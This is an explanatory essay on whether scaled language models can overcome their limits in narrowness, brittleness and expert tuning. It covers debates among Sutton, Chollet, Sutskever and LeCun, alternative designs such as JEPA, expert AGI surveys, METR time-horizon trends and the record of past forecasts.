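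Patel replied that reinforcement learning already gives language models a goal, such as solving a maths problem, and that pretraining makes this possible by letting them get some answers right at the start. As the two-button example showed, a policy learns very slowly if it is rarely right at first.

Sutton agreed that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said that doing so had always turned out badly in practice, because people become attached to the knowledge and neglect the methods that scale. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, and its successor AlphaZero beat it without using any.

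But AlphaGo was already better than any person, so starting from human games did not stop it from surpassing them. According to StationLM, Patel compared human text in a follow-up to fossil fuels, which can get a civilisation started even though they run out. Go also suits Sutton's argument unusually well. A program can easily play millions of games, and the winner is always clear, while a robot or a hospital gets much less feedback and its mistakes do more harm.

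By 2026, the disagreement had narrowed. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, but he objected to ending the learning there. Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous computation well but he expects the limited supply of human text to hold them back.

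Developers hope to overcome that limit with artificial data and simulations. Sutton and Javed think this is a mistake, because the world is far more complex than any simulation and engineers have to correct the simulation whenever it is wrong. They would let the agent build and correct its own simulation. The plan is reasonable, but Oak Lab has so far described aims and algorithms rather than a system that can compete with a large language model.

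### Searching for programs

Chollet wants systems that build a new program for each new problem, instead of relying on a huge stock of learned skills. In a grid puzzle, such a program might rotate the grid, find the largest shape and colour it red. A few examples can be enough to identify the right program, because any candidate that fails to reproduce one of them can be ruled out.

Program search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 50 possible operations and a solution six operations long, there are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, programs to try. If a neural network can narrow each choice to the five most promising operations, only 15,625 remain. Chollet therefore proposes using a network to guide the search.

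Reasoning models arguably do this already. When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet guessed that it was using a form of "deep learning-guided program search", carried out in ordinary language. OpenAI had not explained how the model worked. Newer models also write real programs and test them, as Astra did in the maze. Chollet may have been right about the method but too pessimistic about whether developers of language models would arrive at it.

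Small recursive networks take a different approach to the same puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from October 2025, has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly applies the same network to improve its answer. It solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1's puzzles and 8% of ARC-AGI-2's, better than many language models thousands of times its size, which shows that some kinds of reasoning need very little scale. But it was trained only on puzzles, so it is as narrow as the image classifiers of 2015 and can't translate a letter or even read a question.

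### How much data people need

These critics disagree about the remedy, but they all think people learn from far less data than machines do. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," Sutskever told Patel. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect the second student to have the better career.

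Driving is a common example of how much less practice people need than machines. Sutskever estimates that a teenager needs about 10 hours of practice, LeCun estimates 20, and Florida law requires 50. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 200 million miles come to 8 million hours, or 160,000 times Florida's requirement.

Comparing Waymo's mileage with a teenager's driving practice overstates the difference in how much experience each needs to learn to drive. Waymo drives most of those miles to carry passengers, so they don't measure how much its system needed to learn. The company also has to meet a higher standard than a teenager who has just passed a test. And the teenager starts with 16 years of other experience, or about 90,000 waking hours.

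Sutskever accepts that evolution supplied much of people's ability in vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But he does not think this explains how people learn maths and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning than current models do.

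Language learning gives his argument some support. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by adolescence, while Kakao's model trained on 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. The comparison is not quite fair, because the model also learned far more facts than any child knows. Still, nobody has trained a model to speak as well as a teenager using only as many words as a teenager has heard.

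The brain's better way of learning could itself come from evolution, though. Engineers spend months choosing a network's design, initial weights and learning rates, and evolution may have done similar work on the brain over a vastly longer time. If so, the efficient learner that Sutskever admires is the product of an enormous search. Its method would be no less worth copying, but it might be hard to find.

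V-JEPA 2 is an interesting test because its training resembled a teenager's, with a long period of video followed by 62 hours of robot data. It was trained on more than ten times as many hours of video as a 16-year-old has been awake, and it then grasped a box a quarter of the time. So changing what the network predicts has not yet made it learn as efficiently as a person. Sutskever says he has ideas about how to achieve that, but he has not published them.

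### A recipe that kept changing

Judged by results alone, scaled models are far ahead of alternative designs. By late 2026, the alternatives had moved cups, solved simulated mazes and done well on puzzles. Over the same period, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard test rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

Their budgets were also far larger. Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on one GPU in a few hours. A good idea can start small. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the image network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, needed two GPUs, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But Patel noted that the transformer became well regarded because it kept working as models got larger, and many ideas don't. The best new optimisers, for example, lost most of their advantage over AdamW as models grew from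 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

The leading models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. They are still mostly transformers first trained to predict the next token, but developers have added reinforcement learning for reasoning, tools, written memory, mixtures of experts and new optimisers. Some of these changes had large effects without making the model bigger, as did preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Others, such as reinforcement learning, needed a capable pretrained model to start from.

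Whether "scaling" was enough therefore depends partly on what the word means. Sutskever raised this point about new training methods when he asked, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" If scaling means the 2020 recipe with more computation, developers stopped relying on it years ago. If it means any method that improves with more computation, JEPA and Sutton's agents would count too.

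Quotations in this debate need careful reading for the same reason. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I bet there is another new architecture to find" that would be as big an advance as the transformer. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission. But Altman predicted that a better architecture exists, which is weaker than claiming that current ones cannot reach general intelligence. He also suggested using AI to look for it.

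### Would a new design need less tuning?

A design that learned from less data could still be hard to train, as early JEPA models were. The ordinary loss for next-token prediction has no extra weights to set, but JEPA losses have them to prevent collapse, in which the model gives every input the same representation. *UniJEPA* (2026) counts six loss hyperparameters for V-JEPA 2, five for its predecessor and one for LeWorldModel.

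Reducing the number of settings to one is an improvement because a grid search grows quickly with each added setting. With only λ to tune, an engineer can repeatedly halve the range and finish in a handful of training runs. Maes and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed across four simulated tasks, and LeWorldModel beat the comparable earlier method on the harder ones. It did worse on the simplest, in which an agent moves between two rooms, possibly because such simple data don't fit the bell curve that the penalty imposes. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduced the penalty, also reports stable results over a range of λ for image networks.

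But these counts cover only the loss. LeWorldModel is built from transformers and trained by gradient descent, so someone still has to choose the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers, and the limits on stable learning rates still apply. When Zholus and colleagues scaled up world models, they found that normalising part of the attention calculation was particularly important for keeping large models stable. They also had to replace V-JEPA 2's encoder with a newer version, because the world models built on the old one did not improve predictably with size. *H-JEPA* adds more choices, including the number of levels and how far ahead each level predicts.

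The data need tuning too. Assran and colleagues set the proportions of their video sources by hand. Even a trained model can fail when the starting conditions change. *FF-JEPA* (2026) reports that the standard LeWorldModel failed at a block-pushing task when the starting positions were random.

DreamerV3 used one configuration for more than 150 tasks and is still the best evidence that a system with a world model can need little tuning. But much of this robustness came from careful scaling of rewards and returns, not from the world model itself.

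Sutton and Javed's plan would remove the most important setting, the overall learning rate, which an engineer still has to choose with AdamW. In their design, the network would learn a separate step size for every weight during training, so that weights holding old knowledge would hardly move while others adapted quickly. Javed says developers could not add this to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. A procedure that learns step sizes usually has a step size of its own, though, and nobody has yet shown that this one would be easier to choose at the scale of a large language model.

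## How long are these limits expected to last?

Most AI forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they are a poor guide to how long the three limits will last because the limits could end at different times. A system could do any office job while a few specialists at its developer still chose its learning rates. Developers could automate all their tuning and still sell a model that fails when a customer's form has an unusual layout. Forecasters have said a lot about narrowness, less about brittleness and hardly anything about expert tuning.

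### Surveys of experts

Sceptics often quote a survey in AAAI (2025), a scientific society's report on the future of AI research. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, presents the result as a verdict that the industry is heading for a dead end, but a respondent could give that answer and still expect AGI quite soon from scaling plus one new idea. According to van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, so most did not work where developers train the largest models.

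The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the report found in the systems of the time, including poor long-term planning and an inability to learn continuously. Planning has improved a great deal since then, judging by scores on ARC-AGI-3's games, but released models still don't learn continuously. It is hard to say whether the progress counts against the 76%, because developers have both changed their methods and scaled them up.

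The older surveys by the research group AI Impacts show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. In late 2023, the group asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. The previous year's survey had put that date at 2060. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that the respondents had not thought about it very carefully, or that they expected people to keep preferring human priests and artists.

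The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel most recently asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

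The condition is easy to overlook. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though this is only an approximation because the medians come from separate questions. The definition also leaves out physical work, so a system could meet it and still fail at LeCun's example of clearing a dinner table. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047. Both groups answered months before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

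### The length of tasks that models can finish

METR, an evaluation organisation, publishes the best-known measured trend in the length of tasks AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it is expected to complete half the time. The horizon uses human time to measure difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

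In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) at METR estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Instead, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR has since added longer and harder tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the trend has clearly sped up.

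Earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computation. That is a doubling every 3.6 months, so growth had not slowed by November. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had projected that agents would manage a month of software work, or 167 hours, by the end of 2027. At the latest doubling time, they would go from 27 hours to 167 by around September of that year.

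A program can check the answers to these tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also finds a clear acceleration since the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's November update included some of this harder-to-verify work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

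### Reliability

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful if somebody can easily check its work and try again, but much less useful for tasks like paying invoices. METR therefore also publishes time horizons for 80% success, which are far shorter.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

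The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The longer horizon for Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and the shorter one from the Forecasting Research Institute. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

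METR gets these numbers by fitting an S-shaped curve to an agent's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Mythos Preview imply a k of about 0.84. On the same curve, the model would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. That number is only an illustration, because nobody has measured it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks and that a few faulty ones could distort the result.

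Trying again helps less than the 50% figure suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts could help only with the rest.

The panel also forecast the 80% horizon. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. For the end of 2026, the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days later, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, so most of the growth both groups expected by December had already happened. If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since that model's release in April, it passed eight hours around September. METR says the two trends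 have been very similar, but the September date is still an extrapolation.

Reliability in ordinary work looks much worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a writer sceptical about fast timelines, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents. He calculates that the agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

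Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knows the code may finish up to ten times faster. A task that takes the newcomer two hours might then count as 12 minutes of work inside OpenAI. Naam's OpenAI figure also includes his own adjustment for vague requests and broken tools. But he is right that real work is messier than the benchmark, and METR agrees. In its studies, agents did worse on messy tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

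In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its general capabilities index.

An agent with a long horizon at 99% success on METR's collection of tasks could still be brittle in use, failing after an unfamiliar change. The panel was not asked when a Go program will withstand an opponent trained to beat it, and no trend line exists for that.

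### Learning a job after release

Language models do not retain what they learn on the job, a part of narrowness that broad training has not removed. Dwarkesh Patel has made one of the few forecasts of when this might change. Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a language model. Its first few suggestions are bad, but after he rewrites them and complains, it starts to suggest good paragraphs. By the next session, it has lost what it learned about his taste. He thinks summaries of past sessions might be enough for programming but not for most jobs, just as nobody could learn the saxophone from a previous student's notes. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

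In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that developers were spending heavily to train particular skills into their models before release. He argued that most of this effort would be pointless if they were close to a system that could learn a job as people do. This is decent evidence that the companies did not expect such a system soon. But they also have to sell the models they have now, so they might train in those skills even if they expected a better learner in two years.

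### What the companies say, and an outside check

OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and later announced that it had met that goal. Help Net Security describes the standard as carrying out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI decides what counts as success in both cases, and it has a commercial interest in reporting success.

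OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has estimated that the company is 70 to 80% of the way to general intelligence. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Neither figure is a measurement, and each man runs a company that would benefit if he were right. Even if Brockman's percentage were accurate, it would not give a date, since the last fifth of a project can take longer than the rest.

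METR has directly examined progress inside Anthropic, and Newsroom America summarises its finding as AI perhaps doubling the pace of AI progress there. If that speed-up lasted and spread, work that forecasters expect to take ten years would take five. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

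### The record of past forecasts

Sceptics have often been wrong about particular abilities. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, expected superhuman play in about ten years, but AlphaGo arrived two years later. In January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions the next year. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2025, but *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that AI could probably already do so at the time of the survey.

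Optimists have more often been wrong about general ability. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. A few months after that date, the best models still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3's games.

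The two kinds of mistake are compatible. A sceptic who names one thing AI can't do gives developers a specific goal, which they often reach, whereas a forecast of general intelligence fails if even one important ability is missing. People also remember the most embarrassing predictions, so these examples don't show how accurate the average forecast was.

Recent forecasts have moved back and forth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* says that reasoning models led many people to expect AGI sooner, but that the excitement then wore off. Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, has a superhuman programmer arriving about a year and a half earlier than its writers actually expected. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a swing back towards shorter timelines, citing evidence that included AI companies' revenue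 and METR's graph.

Some cautious forecasts made in this period were already too low. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was about 2 times, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

### Why Alex Irpan changed his mind

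Alex Irpan, whose 2018 essay described the failures of deep reinforcement learning, has published AGI forecasts three times. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people in at least 95% of economically valuable work.

| Year of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

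Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, admits that his exact years come from gut feeling, but he gives reasons for moving them earlier. One is that he had assumed, as other researchers do, that future researchers would find their tools as awkward as current ones, and he realised this was a mistake. Another is that small improvements multiply, so if ten parts of the work each get 1.26 times better, the total improvement is tenfold.

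He had also expected a shortage of labelled data to stall progress, because people would have to label several times as many examples for each tenfold increase in model size. Then GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text. In 2015, he attributed half of progress to computation and half to better algorithms. By 2020, he put computation's share at 65%, and by 2024 at about 80%.

In the 2020 post, Irpan imagined how AGI could arrive soon. Somebody would build a popular product on a large language model, the revenue would pay for bigger models, and research would narrow to the methods that scale. He judged this unlikely. After ChatGPT's success, Irpan (2024) wrote, "And then everything I thought was unlikely came true." He had also guessed that giving GPT-3 anything like intent would be very hard, but fine-tuning on examples of instructions was enough to make a model act as if it had some.

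His median has stayed at 2045 since 2020, and only the early end of his forecast has moved. He thinks AGI will come fairly soon if scaling keeps working and will take a long time if it stops, so a single median date describes his view badly.

Irpan did not take back his earlier criticism. He still calls reinforcement learning from scratch horribly inefficient.

### Tuning

None of these surveys covers when developers will be able to stop choosing hyperparameters. Irpan's posts come closest to a forecast. In 2020, he suggested that models that can write code might let automatic search go beyond the limits people set for it, as agents that edit training programs now do. In 2024, he considered whether training ever larger models might become so difficult that progress would stall, since people seem to learn how to do it mostly from experience. He thought this unlikely because engineers had scaled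 up other huge projects, such as the Apollo programme, but admitted he had no specific argument against it.

He also reported that people who train language models on human preferences had told him almost any reinforcement learning algorithm gives acceptable results if the preference data are good. In later experiments by Khatri and colleagues, some recipes became unstable or levelled off early, which suggests that this view was too optimistic for long training runs on problems with checkable answers.

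The measured trends point towards less manual work, though they cover only parts of the job. OpenAI's agents improved quickly during 2026 but still failed in most of their attempts to launch a training run. Improving a recipe that experts have already tuned is harder. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 trying to cut it further. The best two, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. People spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that fail.

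Those models are already out of date. OpenAI's staff disagree about what comes next, according to Infobae. Some say that the agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before using it at scale. Another said they had no confidence that people would stay better than the agents at coming up with ideas for much longer.
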